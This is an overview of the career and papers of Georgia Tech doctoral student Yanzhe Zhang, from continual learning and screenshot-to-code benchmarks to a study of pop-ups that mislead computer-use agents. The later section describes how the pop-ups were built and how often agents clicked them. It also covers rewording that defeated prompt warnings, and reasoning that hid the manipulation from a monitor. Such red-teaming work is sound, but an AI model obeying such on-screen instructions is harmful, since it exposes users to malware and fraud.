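# The career and research of Yanzhe Zhang

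## Education, doctoral training and present position

Yanzhe Zhang (张彦哲) is a doctoral student in computer science at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. Zhang studies language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Zhang's recent work is mostly about what happens when someone tries to mislead a model that is operating a computer or handling another person's private information. Zhang's adviser is Diyi Yang, who taught at Georgia Tech when the two first published together and now teaches at Stanford University. Nearly all of Zhang's papers have co-authors, and Yang is one of them on most. In April 2026 Georgia Tech announced a talk in which Zhang would propose a doctoral thesis titled *Building and Stress-Testing Robust AI Agent Systems for Real-World Deployment*.

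### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model takes in text and produces text. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes in images, but it still produces only text. Given a screenshot of a web page, it can answer questions about the page. Because code is text, it can also write the code to draw the page, so it can work as a rough web developer.

An agent is a language model or VLM that takes a series of actions, such as clicking or sending email, to carry out a task. The model only produces text, so ordinary software performs the actions. The software gives the model the task and a screenshot, and the model writes out an action, such as a click at a particular spot. The software performs the click and sends back a new screenshot, and this repeats until the model outputs that the task is finished or it reaches the step limit. An agent that operates a computer this way, by clicking, scrolling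 and typing, is a computer-use agent. A drawback of this design is that everything on the screen becomes input to the model, including anything a stranger has put there, and Zhang's best-known safety experiment, on pop-ups, depends on this.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Zhang helped to make one called EgoNormia (2025), whose abstract appears on the author page *Yanzhe Zhang* in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language technology. EgoNormia has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos. The questions test whether a model understands how to behave around others, and the best vision-language model (VLM) scored 54%. Scoring is easy because every question has a right option. To test an agent, researchers need a working copy of a website or desktop and a way to check whether the agent completed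 its task. They also have to decide what to measure, since a single success rate would not show whether an agent clicked on something harmful while completing its task.

### From Zhejiang University to Georgia Tech

Zhang, who also goes by Steven, received a bachelor's degree from Zhejiang University in 2021 and then went to Georgia Tech to work with Yang, according to Zhang's home page. By then, Zhang was already collaborating with Yang's group or about to start. NAACL, the North American conference on computational linguistics, published a joint paper in 2021 on continual learning, the problem of training a model on tasks one after another without losing its skill at the earlier ones. Yufan Huang is the first author and Zhang the second, and both names have an asterisk on the home page, which usually means that the two contributed equally.

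Jiaao Chen, who also co-wrote that paper, had finished a degree at Zhejiang two years before Zhang and was by then one of Yang's doctoral students. It is unclear whether Zhang came to the group through Chen.

It is unclear when Zhang began the doctorate. The home page still describes Zhang as "a second-year computer science Ph.D. student", but the publications listed below that line run into 2024. Because we don't know when Zhang wrote the description, counting back from it would be guesswork. The 2026 Georgia Tech notice gives no start date either.

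Zhang spent the summers of 2022 and 2023 as a research intern at Adobe Research, working with Ruiyi Zhang. They co-wrote at least two papers. In the 2022 paper, they studied why including worked examples in a model's input helps, and found that strings of random tokens (the word fragments a model processes) did surprisingly well in their place. In the 2023 paper, they trained a VLM to read text inside images. The home page does not link either paper to a particular summer, though the dates fit.

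It also has a short statement of interests. Zhang wanted models that keep learning new tasks, carry knowledge from one to the next, and are more robust, interpretable and efficient. Zhang also wanted them to connect with "other modalities and humans", where modalities are kinds of input such as images or sound. The statement does not mention agents, although one of the 2024 papers listed below it is about teams of them. The thesis proposal two years later was entirely about agents. Continual learning had dropped out, and the interest that remained was robustness, meaning that a system keeps working when its input is not what its builders expected.

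### One adviser, two universities

Yang was an assistant professor in Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing from August 2019 to August 2022, and became an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford University in September 2022. Zhang did not transfer, and the 2026 notice describes Zhang as a Ph.D. student in Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing, advised by Yang.

Yang kept a formal tie to Georgia Tech, her former employer. Its directory entry, *Diyi Yang*, lists her as an adjunct professor, a title universities commonly give to someone whose main post is elsewhere. She is affiliated there with the School of Interactive Computing and the machine learning centre.

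Yang's research group, the Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, studies "socially aware" language processing and how people and AI systems work together. It is now part of the Stanford NLP Group (NLP is natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language). The group already used the SALT name before the move, but the account where Zhang and colleagues released their code changed. They used GT-SALT for the 2021 paper and two from the spring of 2022, then SALT-NLP for a paper at the end of 2022, and they were still using SALT-NLP in 2026.

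Zhang also reports visiting Stanford NLP on the home page, but gives no dates. Yang's lab is part of that group, so Zhang most likely went to work with the adviser and the other students while remaining formally enrolled at Georgia Tech.

Other students were in a similar position, including Jiaao Chen, who began with Yang in August 2019 and finished in May 2024. On a page hosted by Stanford, Chen gives the doctorate as "Georgia Institute of Technology / Stanford University". Zhang's is listed only under Georgia Tech. This is consistent with Yang's official Stanford profile, which names Chenglei Si, Yijia Shao, Michael Ryan and Caleb Ziems, all co-authors of Zhang's, among her doctoral advisees but does not name Zhang.

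Under Georgia Tech's *Requirements for the Doctoral Degree*, a student should spend at least one full-time semester in residence. A candidate may get permission to do the research elsewhere if the chair of the school approves and a Georgia Tech faculty member directs the project. A second adviser in Atlanta would make the second condition easy to meet. It is unclear whether Zhang needed this permission, and the notice gives no reason for the arrangement.

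The second adviser is Zsolt Kira, an associate professor who leads the Robotics Perception and Learning lab at Georgia Tech. Kira and Yang taught a Georgia Tech course together in spring 2022, according to Yang's teaching record at Stanford University. Kira studies generalisation and robustness, or whether a system that does well in training still does well in unfamiliar conditions. Zhang's research addresses much the same concern in software rather than robots. In October 2026, Kira's lab reported a workshop paper on deception by VLM agents that act in a physical or simulated space. The list of Kira's students at Georgia Tech does not include Zhang, but this means little because Zhang's main adviser is someone else.

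### Which papers are Zhang's

Yanzhe Zhang is not a rare name, and a search for the publications will turn up at least one other person who has it. The ACL Anthology credits 13 papers to a single Yanzhe Zhang, and Yang is a co-author of 11. The other two, both from 2026, are about speech. One presents AudioPrivacy, a set of 227.3 hours of recordings from 1,000 people for testing how much can be inferred about people from their voices or even their footsteps. The other describes training a model to judge the quality of synthetic speech.

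Those two papers are very probably by a different Yanzhe Zhang. They share four co-authors, including Yong Qin, and none of the co-authors on either paper appears on any of the eleven papers with Yang. The code for the speech-quality paper is also in a different research group's account. The co-authors are better evidence than the subject, because the Zhang at Georgia Tech has also worked on speech, as second author of a 2025 voice-assistant paper with William Held, who was then also Yang's student. The Anthology seems to have merged two people with the same name into one entry.

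There is a similar doubt about the directory of Stanford's School of Engineering, which lists a Yanzhe Zhang as "Graduate, Computer Science" but omits the year of admission that it gives for doctoral students nearby in the list. The entry could reflect a long visit to Stanford NLP or refer to a different Yanzhe Zhang, so it does not show that Zhang has a Stanford degree.

Excluding the two speech papers, Zhang is first author of two of the eleven papers in the Anthology, the 2022 one on continual learning and the 2025 one on pop-ups. Zhang is second author of six and is listed further down on the other three. Zhang's home page marks two of the second-author papers, the NAACL 2021 paper and a 2024 preprint on turning screenshots into web pages, as equal contributions.

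The count of eleven also understates Zhang's output, because the Anthology covers language conferences and Zhang has published at others. Those papers include first-author work on vision-language models that read text and on how image generators depict men and women.

### The thesis proposal of May 2026

Zhang was scheduled to present a doctoral proposal online on Tuesday 5 May 2026. Georgia Tech doctoral students present a proposal before becoming formal candidates for the degree. It names the adviser and the topic and sets out how the student plans to meet the objectives. The dissertation and an oral examination come later. Zhang's committee consists of Yang, Kira, Kartik Goyal of Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing, and Polo Chau of its School of Computational Science and Engineering. When the proposal was announced, Zhang was a doctoral student who had not yet defended the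 dissertation.

Zhang's thesis proposal first presents methods for building and evaluating systems with new capabilities. The systems generate websites from visual designs or produce "generative interfaces", where a model answers a request by making a small interactive page instead of a block of chat. The proposal then examines risks, showing that computer-use agents are vulnerable to pop-ups and that large-scale simulation can uncover ways agents give away private information.

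The research described so far is complete, but the last part of the proposal is a plan for a framework to study the "fundamental reliability challenges" that, in Zhang's view, underlie these failures. That phrase suggests the failures have a common cause. An agent that clicks on a fake pop-up has been fooled by something on a screen, while an agent that discloses a secret has misjudged what it may tell and to whom. If both errors come from the same weakness, one improvement in training might reduce both. If they are only superficially similar, developers will have to address them separately, and a general framework will list the failures more than explain them. The proposal's abstract leaves open how Zhang intends to find out which is the case.

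Other researchers were pursuing reliability at the same time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that two years of rapid gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. The more accurate models still gave different results from one run to the next, did worse when someone reworded the instructions, and often failed to predict when they would succeed. The paper breaks reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures, because an average success rate gives too little information. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might complete the same seven tasks out of ten on every attempt, in which case a user can learn which jobs to give it. Or it might have a 70% chance at each task every time, and then the user has to check everything.

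All three of those weaknesses can appear without an attacker, whereas in Zhang's pop-up study someone deliberately tries to mislead the agent. A framework that covers both would have to show how much of an agent's trouble with hostile input is the same unsteadiness it shows in ordinary use.

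## From continual learning to models that read images and write web pages, 2021 to 2025

Zhang's earliest papers were about continual learning, which tries to teach a neural network new tasks without losing its old skills. That loss is called catastrophic forgetting. A network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them to reduce errors on the examples it is given. If all the examples come from the new task, nothing in the training discourages a change that ruins an old skill. Retraining on the data from every task would help, but this gets slower with each new task, and the old data may be private.

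### Continual learning

While still at Zhejiang University, Zhang worked on a method for models that sort text into categories. In *Continual Learning for Text Classification with Information Disentanglement Based Regularization*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) split a model's internal representation of a sentence into a part useful for every task and a part specific to one, and used separate penalties to limit changes to each. They also saved 1% of the old examples to train on again. After five tasks, average accuracy was 30.3% with plain retraining, 69.7% with replay of saved examples, and 73.2% with the full method, so most of the improvement came from replay.

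Zhang's first paper as lead author, *Continual Sequence Generation with Adaptive Compositional Modules* (Zhang, Wang and Yang, 2022), took on a harder version, in which the model has to write text instead of choosing a label. It gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, five tasks in a row. Some sequences had similar tasks, such as turning lists of facts about restaurants, hotels and televisions into sentences. Others mixed in news summaries, database queries and customer-service dialogue.

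Earlier researchers had mostly either retrained the whole model for each task, which made the tasks interfere with each other, or frozen the model and inserted small networks, called adapters, into every layer for every task. Using separate adapters keeps the model from forgetting earlier tasks, but what it learns on one task cannot help it with another, and the number of adapters grows with each task. Zhang and the co-authors wanted to add an adapter only where no existing one would work.

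To find out where that is, they put one new adapter into each layer beside the *k* adapters already there, and run the layer's output *o* through all of them. The layer then passes on a weighted average:

*h* = λ₁A₁(*o*) + … + λₖ₊₁Aₖ₊₁(*o*)

Here A₁ to Aₖ are the old adapters, Aₖ₊₁ is the new one, and the weights λ add up to 1. Training on the new task changes only the weights and the new adapter. Afterwards, each layer uses whichever adapter has the largest weight.

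This procedure could easily add a new adapter in every layer, since the new one is free to fit the task and the old ones are frozen. The method therefore starts each old adapter with e^(2c) times the weight of the new one, where c is a positive number chosen in advance. It also penalises weights that are nearly equal, because picking the largest would then mean little. In one sequence of tasks, GPT-2 began with hotels and moved on to a rather different data set about restaurants, for which the method added adapters in five of the model's 12 layers. The third task came from the same collection as the hotel task, and the model reused the hotel adapters in every layer.

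Reusing an adapter brings back the original problem, because training it for the new task also changes it for the old one. To counter this, the method replays examples that the model generates. While learning each task, the model also learns to write examples of it, complete with answers, when it receives a special marker. Before the next task, the model generates a batch of these examples, which are mixed into the new training data. The method skips this step when the new task shares no adapters with an old one. Removing replay hurt performance more than removing any other part tested.

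| Method | Parameters trained (millions) | Average score, similar tasks | Average score, dissimilar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the whole model on each task | 124.5 | 44.2 | 28.1 |
| The same, with generated examples (LAMOL) | 124.5 | 66.6 | 58.3 |
| New adapters for every task | 9.0 | 64.2 | 59.3 |
| One shared set of adapters, with generated examples | 1.8 | 65.7 | 56.2 |
| Reuse or add adapters (the authors' method) | 2.4 similar, 6.6 dissimilar | 66.0 | 60.1 |

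The new method did best on dissimilar tasks. On similar ones LAMOL, a method from 2019, scored slightly higher, but the authors left it out of the ranking because it trains about 50 times as many parameters. The margins over separate adapters are small, at 1.8 and 0.8 points. It is more impressive that the same procedure worked on both kinds of sequence, since LAMOL and the shared adapters both fell behind on dissimilar tasks. The new method takes longer to train, because it needs a round of training just to choose its adapters.

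### Nonsense examples and altered names

The random-token result came later in 2022, in *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario*, led by Hongxin Zhang with Yanzhe Zhang as second author. The team trained a model to find the names of people, places and organisations from only five examples of each kind, with worked examples attached to every input. Its F1 score, which combines the share of names it found with the share of its guesses that were right, was 28.7 without worked examples, 46.3 with real ones and 41.3 when random tokens replaced every word in them. The benefit had nearly disappeared by 20 training examples of each kind, so the finding applies to models trained on very little data.

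Zhang also contributed to a paper, led by Aaron Reich, on deliberately making the same kind of task harder. According to its abstract on *Yanzhe Zhang*, altering names and the words around them dramatically reduced the performance of leading systems, and training on altered examples recovered some of the loss. This was an early example of Zhang's work on inputs designed to make a model fail.

### Reading the text in a picture

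Zhang turned to images in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). The team prompted three image generators for "a woman" or "a man" in the same 16 situations. People then marked which of 15 items of clothing appeared, so nobody had to guess gender from looks. The generators drew dresses and skirts more often for women and suits more often for men, and all three struggled to draw a man in a dress even when explicitly prompted to. CogView2 had the smallest gap but also drew fewer of the listed items than the others, so a small gap did not necessarily mean equal treatment.

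Yanzhe Zhang next worked with Ruiyi Zhang and others at Adobe on a weakness of VLMs, which in early 2023 could describe a photograph fairly well but often misread a poster or a book cover. *LLaVAR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds on LLaVA, an open VLM with three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small matrix converts these into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer.

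Zhang and coauthors suspected that the model read text poorly because its training images were mostly ordinary photographs with little writing in them. Resolution was another problem. The encoder received pictures shrunk to 224 or 336 pixels square, and in their tests accuracy fell sharply once the letters were less than seven pixels tall. They chose to train the model to read rather than add the output of separate text-recognition software to its input, which takes more computation because the input is longer.

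For that they needed pictures with text, which they took from LAION, a very large public collection of web images. An automatic classifier made a first selection. They then sorted a sample into 100 groups by appearance and picked 14 by hand, containing things like posters, book covers, advertisements and logos. From these they made two sets of training data:

- **A rough set of 422,000 images.** The request was always some version of "identify any text visible", and the answer was whatever the text-recognition software had found, mistakes included.
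- **A cleaner set of 16,000 conversations.** The authors gave GPT-4, in a version that could not see images, two software readings of the text and an automatic caption, and had it write questions and answers about the picture. On one children's book, one program read "Under the Seal" and the other "Under the Sea!", and GPT-4 used the right title. This set cost about $300.

The first stage of training used the rough set and adjusted only the small matrix. The language model was frozen during this stage, so the software's mistakes could not degrade the text it generates. The second stage used the cleaner set and trained the language model too.

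At the higher resolution, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 48.5% on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, and from 28.9% to 39.2% on ST-VQA, a similar set. It also rose from 11.0% to 23.8% on book covers and from 6.9% to 11.6% on documents. The largest gain in the main comparison is 12.8 points, less than the improvement of "up to 20%" given in the abstract. The appendix includes gains of about 20 points, on a set of 80 images with curved text and in versions of the model with a second, higher-resolution image encoder.

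The scoring is also generous, because an answer counts as right if the correct words appear anywhere in it. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's conversations with raw text from the recognition software, accuracy was about as good as with the conversations alone. But when they asked this version who wrote a book, it printed all the text it had recognised on the cover, a problem the benchmark score would not have revealed. The full LLaVAR model gave normal answers, although it still made things up. Shown a film poster, it correctly named Tom Hanks as the star, where LLaVA had named Tom Cruise, but it then said that Hanks directed the film, which was wrong and not shown on the poster.

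*A High-Quality Text-Rich Image Instruction Tuning Dataset via Hybrid Instruction Generation* (2024) describes LLaVAR-2, a later data set that adds explanations to the answers.

In *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data* (2024), William Held, Zhang and colleagues also used a text-only language model to produce training data. They trained a speech model to respond to a recording the way the text model responded to its transcript, so nobody had to write sample answers. Users preferred the resulting voice assistant, DiVA, to a competing model, Qwen 2 Audio, 72% of the time, although training DiVA took less than a hundredth as much computing power.

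### From a screenshot to a web page

*Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models turn screenshots of real web pages into code, whereas earlier tests used simple or artificial pages. The researchers started with about 128,000 pages from a public web archive and removed those that were too long, too simple or duplicated, which left 14,000. Chenglei Si and Zhang, the joint first authors, then checked pages by hand and kept 484. These pages have an average of 158 HTML tags, the labelled pieces that make up a page's code, and use placeholders for pictures and video.

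The model receives a screenshot and has to write code that reproduces the page. Comparing its code with the original code would be unfair, since there are many ways to write the same page. The authors instead display the model's page, take a screenshot and compare the two pictures. Software finds the blocks of text in each and pairs up those with similar wording. There are five scores:

- **Block match** is the area of the paired blocks divided by the area of all blocks in both pictures. Text that is missing or invented lowers it.
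- **Text** is twice the number of characters that two paired blocks share, divided by their total number of characters.
- **Position** is 1 − max(|Δx|, |Δy|), where Δx and Δy are the distances between the centres of paired blocks, as fractions of the page's width and height.
- **Colour** measures how similar the text colours look to the human eye.
- **CLIP** is a general likeness score from an image model, with the text masked out.

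GPT-4o, the best model in the test, did well on the main set. The researchers then collected 80 harder pages. About a quarter of these have more than 500 tags, and about a fifth are not in English.

| GPT-4o's score, given only the screenshot | 484 pages | 80 hard pages |
|---|---|---|
| Block match | 93.0 | 56.6 |
| Text | 98.2 | 89.8 |
| Position | 85.5 | 78.6 |
| Colour | 84.1 | 81.9 |
| CLIP | 90.4 | 87.1 |

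Most of the drop is in block match. The text score covers only matched blocks, so a high text score with a low block match means that the model copied text fairly accurately but left out much of the page. Giving GPT-4o the page's text along with the screenshot raised its block match on the hard pages to 67.7. Showing the model its own attempt as well and asking it to revise raised the score to 72.1. Weaker models left things out even on the main set, where the open model LLaVA 1.6 had a block match of 50.4. Layout was the other common failure.

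Five human annotators also judged, by majority vote, 100 pages that GPT-4V, an older model, had written and revised. They found 49% of the pages close enough to the original to replace it. Without knowing which page was which, they chose the model's version as better designed 64% of the time.

The 64% preference for the generated pages does not show that the model copied the originals well. About half the pages were not judged close enough to replace the originals, and a nicer page is of limited use to someone who asked for a copy. Design2Code suggests that the model had picked up more modern design habits than the original pages showed, which is plausible. The placeholder images may also have hurt the originals, whose designers had planned around real pictures.

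People and automatic scores sometimes disagreed. Annotators preferred one small model, WebSight VLM-8B, to a model the authors had trained, although WebSight's block match score was far lower (55.9 against 78.5). When the authors used the five automatic scores to predict which of two pages people would prefer, more accurate text slightly lowered a page's predicted chance of being chosen. They concluded that annotators judge overall appearance without reading closely, so human preference should not be the only standard. This seems right for web pages, where a wrong price or phone number matters and is easy to overlook.

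### Drawings and questions

In *Sketch2Code*, Li, Zhang and Yang (2024) started from rough sketches instead of screenshots, which are an odd starting point for a designer because the page must already exist. They hired 21 people with design experience to sketch the 484 Design2Code pages. The resulting 731 sketches use crossed boxes for pictures and wavy lines for text.

A sketch doesn't specify colour or wording, so the main score measures only layout. For each kind of element, such as text blocks or buttons, the score is the area the element covers on both pages divided by the total area it covers on either page. This is strict, because a button that moves by its own width scores zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of ten models, with 21.6 out of 100, and annotators found 36% of its layouts satisfactory.

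A sketch alone doesn't show enough to recover the intended page, so the researchers let the model talk to a simulated user, a second language model that had the finished page. The user commented on each attempt in one version, while in the other the model had to ask questions. With comments, the best models gained up to 7.1% in visual similarity, an average of the Design2Code scores, within five rounds. Asking questions rarely produced a significant gain, and any improvement came mostly in the first two rounds.

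Yet seven of the eight professional designers interviewed strongly preferred the version that asks questions. They found it tiring to spell out every detail for an assistant that only follows instructions. The main weakness was the models' questions, each of which lowered visual similarity by 1.12% on average, while each question from a human expert raised it by 0.58%. The experts asked about general style and layout, whereas the models often asked where specific text should go, or about something irrelevant. The simulated user was a smaller problem, since annotators judged 86.7% of its answers faithful to the finished page.

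These scores are now dated, as the newest models in either study are from 2024. Researchers have also moved towards using the files that designers produce. *PSD2Code* (2025) generates code from design files, on the grounds that these suit industrial work better than a picture alone. In early 2024, Si and Zhang were still asking whether a model could copy a static page. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), led by Licheng Zhang of the University of Melbourne, cited company reports of production systems that turn designs into code and ship it. These reports show that the technique is in use, but not how much developers have to correct afterwards.

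### A team of agents

Zhang's work on agents began before the web-page benchmarks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced DyLAN in *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*. DyLAN scores how much each agent in a group contributes to a task, then gives the task to a smaller team of the best ones. According to *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025), a language model also ranks the agents partway through and switches off the weak ones to reduce their influence on the final answer.

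## The study of pop-ups that distract computer-use agents, 2024 to 2025

Computer-use agents read screenshots to decide what to click, whereas the models in the web-page studies read them to copy the page. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) tested whether agents would click on pop-ups that an experienced user would ignore. The paper came out in November 2024 and appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

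The paper uses "pop-up" for any malicious clickable image on the screen. An attacker might get one there by buying advertising space, tampering with a website or sending an email. Earlier attacks on agents were mostly hidden, using faint noise in an image or invisible text on a page. Zhang and the co-authors argued that hiding the attack is unnecessary if the agent works with little supervision, since nobody is watching the screen. They proposed that if a person could still do the task with the pop-up there, the agent should be able to as well.

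The study had no human participants, so the claim that experienced users would ignore these pop-ups is an assumption. It seems reasonable for most of them, though some people would probably also click a button that names what they are trying to do.

### The tasks and the agents

The second author, Tao Yu of the University of Hong Kong, also co-authored OSWorld, one of the study's two test environments. OSWorld gives an agent a working desktop in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and has 369 tasks that use ordinary programs. When the agent stops, a script checks whether it has completed the task. VisualWebArena, the other environment, tests agents in the same way on websites, with tasks that require looking at pictures as well as reading text.

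Agents in 2024 failed most OSWorld tasks even without pop-ups, so Zhang and colleagues used easy ones. They took 50 tasks from OSWorld that had been completed in an earlier run, and 72 from VisualWebArena that other researchers had already selected as easy. The agent had at most 15 steps for an OSWorld task and 30 for a VisualWebArena task.

Zhang and colleagues built agents from five models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five are closed, meaning outsiders cannot inspect their parameters. The researchers chose them because open models did poorly on this kind of task, but they acknowledge that using closed models made it harder to find out why the attack works.

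They also compared two agent designs. One received only the screenshot and had to give the coordinates of each click. The other received the screenshot with a numbered label on every clickable item, along with a text description of each item. They tested both designs in OSWorld but only the labelled one in VisualWebArena.

### What the pop-ups contained

Each pop-up had up to four elements:

- **A short phrase to attract attention.** By default, this was a summary of what the user had asked the agent to do.
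- **An instruction** telling the agent where to click.
- **A banner** that made the image look like an ordinary button.
- **A hidden text description**, of the kind that web pages attach to images. Only the agents with labels received it.

Using the user's own request gives the attacker a large advantage, but someone who buys an advertisement usually doesn't know what a visitor has asked an agent to do. Zhang and coauthors started with an attacker who knew everything, then took away one piece of knowledge at a time to see which pieces mattered.

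### How often the agents clicked

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of steps showing a pop-up in which the agent clicks it. The authors also recorded the task success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes, with and without pop-ups. These are the averages over the five models:

| Setting | Attack success rate (%) | Task success without pop-ups (%) | Task success with pop-ups (%) |
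|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, screenshot only | 93.0 | 15.2 | 3.2 |
| OSWorld, with labels | 92.4 | 35.6 | 6.4 |
| VisualWebArena, with labels | 73.1 | 53.3 | 45.8 |
| Average of the three | 86.2 | 34.7 | 18.5 |

The abstract reports the 86% and a 47% reduction in task success. That reduction is relative, from about 35% to 18%, or 16 percentage points. No model resisted the pop-ups well. The lowest attack success rate in any setting was 62.1%, for GPT-4o in VisualWebArena. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet clicked on every pop-up in OSWorld when it had only the screenshot.

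The figures for task success are less reliable, because some agents completed few tasks even without pop-ups. Gemini 1.5 Pro, using only screenshots, completed three of the 50 OSWorld tasks without pop-ups and two with them. The authors note that their choice of tasks did not guarantee success, since an agent may complete a task on one run and fail on the next. The effect is clearer for the better agents. With labels, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate in OSWorld fell from 58% to 10%, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 52% to 8%.

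In VisualWebArena, the same Claude model clicked on the pop-up in 76.8% of steps, yet it completed 35 tasks instead of 36. The clicks had little effect on completion because the software discarded them, and the agent could carry on from the same page. More than half of these tasks also take five steps or fewer, so an agent that wastes most of its 30 steps can still finish. OSWorld tasks are longer and have a tighter step limit, and most of the attacked agents ran out of steps.

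On a real computer, one click might install malware or open a fraudulent website. Zhang and co-authors therefore say that task success greatly understates the harm, which seems right. The experiment shows that agents would click, but not how much damage would follow or whether an agent would notice and recover.

Pop-ups also appeared at every step where the screen had room for one, which is more often than most ads appear. When Zhang and his coauthors delayed them until after the seventh step, attack success in OSWorld fell only from 93.3% to 80.4% for GPT-4 Turbo with screenshots, and from 91.8% to 88.1% with labels. They suggest that working undisturbed at first made the agent slightly harder to distract.

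### What made the agents click

The authors changed one element at a time to find out which ones mattered. They tested GPT-4 Turbo in OSWorld and GPT-4o in VisualWebArena. The table shows the attack success rate for each version, in percent.

| Version of the pop-up | OSWorld, screenshot only | OSWorld, with labels | VisualWebArena, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
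| Half the size | 87.4 | 90.1 | 60.0 |
| Blank | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| A guess at the user's request | 53.9 | 34.4 | 8.0 |
| A fake virus warning instead of the request | 90.0 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
| No exact location for the click | 11.3 | 72.8 | 58.4 |

The agents almost never clicked on blank pop-ups, so the text was responsible for nearly all of the clicks. But blank pop-ups still lowered task success. In OSWorld with labels, GPT-4 Turbo completed 52% of tasks without pop-ups, 38% with blank ones and 8% with ones that had text. The researchers call the effect of blank pop-ups slight, but a loss of seven tasks out of 50 is a fair amount for pop-ups with no text. Results also vary by chance between runs.

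When the authors replaced the user's actual request with GPT-4o's guess, based on a description of the screen, attack success fell by 61% in relative terms, averaged over the three settings. An attacker who didn't know the request would therefore do much worse than the main reported success rate, particularly on websites. The authors expect that real attackers could guess better, for example by using someone's browsing history, but they did not test this.

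An attacker can use the virus warning without knowing anything about the user, and it worked nearly as well as the standard version on the agent that saw only screenshots. This agent tended to click on the alert to "resolve" it before starting the task. Agents with labels were more resistant. They also received the warning as text, and the authors suspect that safety training on text helped them recognise it.

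The paper's summary says that the attacker hardly needs to know details such as the pop-up's position, which is true of the agents with labels but less true of the agent with only a screenshot, shown in the last row of the table. That agent clicked on just 11.3% of pop-ups when they gave no exact location, about as often as when they gave a random one. The authors attribute this to its trouble working out where the pop-up was on the screen. If so, this weakness protected the agent, and a model that is better at locating things on a screen would lose that protection.

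To study the clicks another way, the researchers read the reasoning that agents write before each action, using 50 examples from successful attacks on each kind of agent in OSWorld. In about 90% of the examples, the agent mentioned the spot or label the pop-up had told it to click. Agents with only a screenshot mentioned the fake button in 52% of examples and the phrase about the user's request in 2%. For agents with labels, the figures were 6% and 62%.

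In some cases the reasoning did not mention the pop-up. One agent was checking flights on an airline's website and correctly wrote that it should click the field for the departure city, but the pop-up influenced the coordinates it then gave. Any defence that monitors an agent's written reasoning for signs of manipulation would have trouble with such a case, because the reasoning looks fine.

The attack tended to fail when the agent had a more obvious next step. If the user had asked a question and the answer was already on the page, the agent usually gave it. If the user had told it to use the terminal, it tended to start typing commands, probably because its training included a lot of code. The attack also failed when the agent decided that the task was finished or impossible.

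### Warning the agents

The authors used the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task, to tell the agents to ignore pop-ups, but this barely helped. Attack success went from 93.3% to 95.9% in the first setting, from 91.8% to 93.4% in the second, and from 62.1% to 60.3% in the third. The authors think the agents could not tell a pop-up from the rest of the screen, so telling them to ignore pop-ups would do little.

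A more specific warning added an instruction to ignore anything on the screen about where to click. This reduced attack success to 52.0% and 72.3% in OSWorld, but left it at 60.2% in VisualWebArena. However, some on-screen instructions are legitimate, and an agent that ignores a form's directions will fill it in badly.

Repeating the warning at every step worked better, but the authors recovered part of the effect by slightly changing the pop-up's wording. With the new wording, the agent clicked in only 10.4% of steps but at least once in 44% of tasks. A low rate per step can still be dangerous in a long task if one click is enough for the attacker. Although the agent clicked on far fewer pop-ups, task success stayed at 10% or below, compared with 18% without pop-ups. The authors suspect that the emphasis on safety made the agent worse at planning.

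Labelling the pop-up as an advertisement did not stop the attacks either. Their success rate stayed above 55% in every setting, and real advertisement labels are usually in smaller print than the ones tested.

The authors conclude with two recommendations. The first is to train agents to ignore distractions and give priority to legitimate instructions, much as companies train employees to spot phishing emails. The study gives some support for this, since warnings in the prompt did so little, but it does not test any training. The second is for people to supervise agents carefully, which would catch many bad clicks because people can easily see the pop-ups. But the study assumed that agents will work with little or no supervision, and an agent that someone has to watch at every step saves that person little time. The authors leave the question of when a person most needs to step in to future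 work.

### Later tests of agents on risky or cluttered screens

Other researchers soon included pop-ups in broader tests. In *RiOSWorld*, Jingyi Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) built 492 risky tasks on the OSWorld system and cited the pop-up study as one source of their ideas. The tasks cover 13 kinds of risk, including phishing emails, fake login pages and harmful user requests. Fifty of the tasks involve pop-ups or advertisements.

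The team scored each attempt in two ways. A language model judged from the agent's reasoning and actions whether it intended to take the risky action, and fixed rules checked whether it did, for instance by testing where a click landed. For pop-ups and advertisements, the ten models averaged 90.3% on intent and 57.2% on completion. Completion ranged from 14.0% for GPT-4.1 to 83.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

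Yang and colleagues noticed that agents often clicked a pop-up by accident when they tried to close it and missed the small "X". The rules count these clicks as failures, although the agent was trying to do something sensible. Accidents cannot explain much of Zhang's earlier result, because his agents hardly ever clicked on blank pop-ups. The RiOSWorld rates are also likely to be higher than in ordinary use, since the team mostly removed tasks in which agents seldom behaved unsafely.

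Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, removed the attacker altogether. They added nine everyday disturbances to the OSWorld tasks, such as a change of screen resolution, a lost network connection or a pop-up from a messaging program, which made 3,321 tasks in all. These pop-ups were not trying to mislead anyone, but they did considerable damage:

| Agent | Task success, clean screen (%) | Task success, ordinary pop-ups (%) |
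|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2 | 10.3 |
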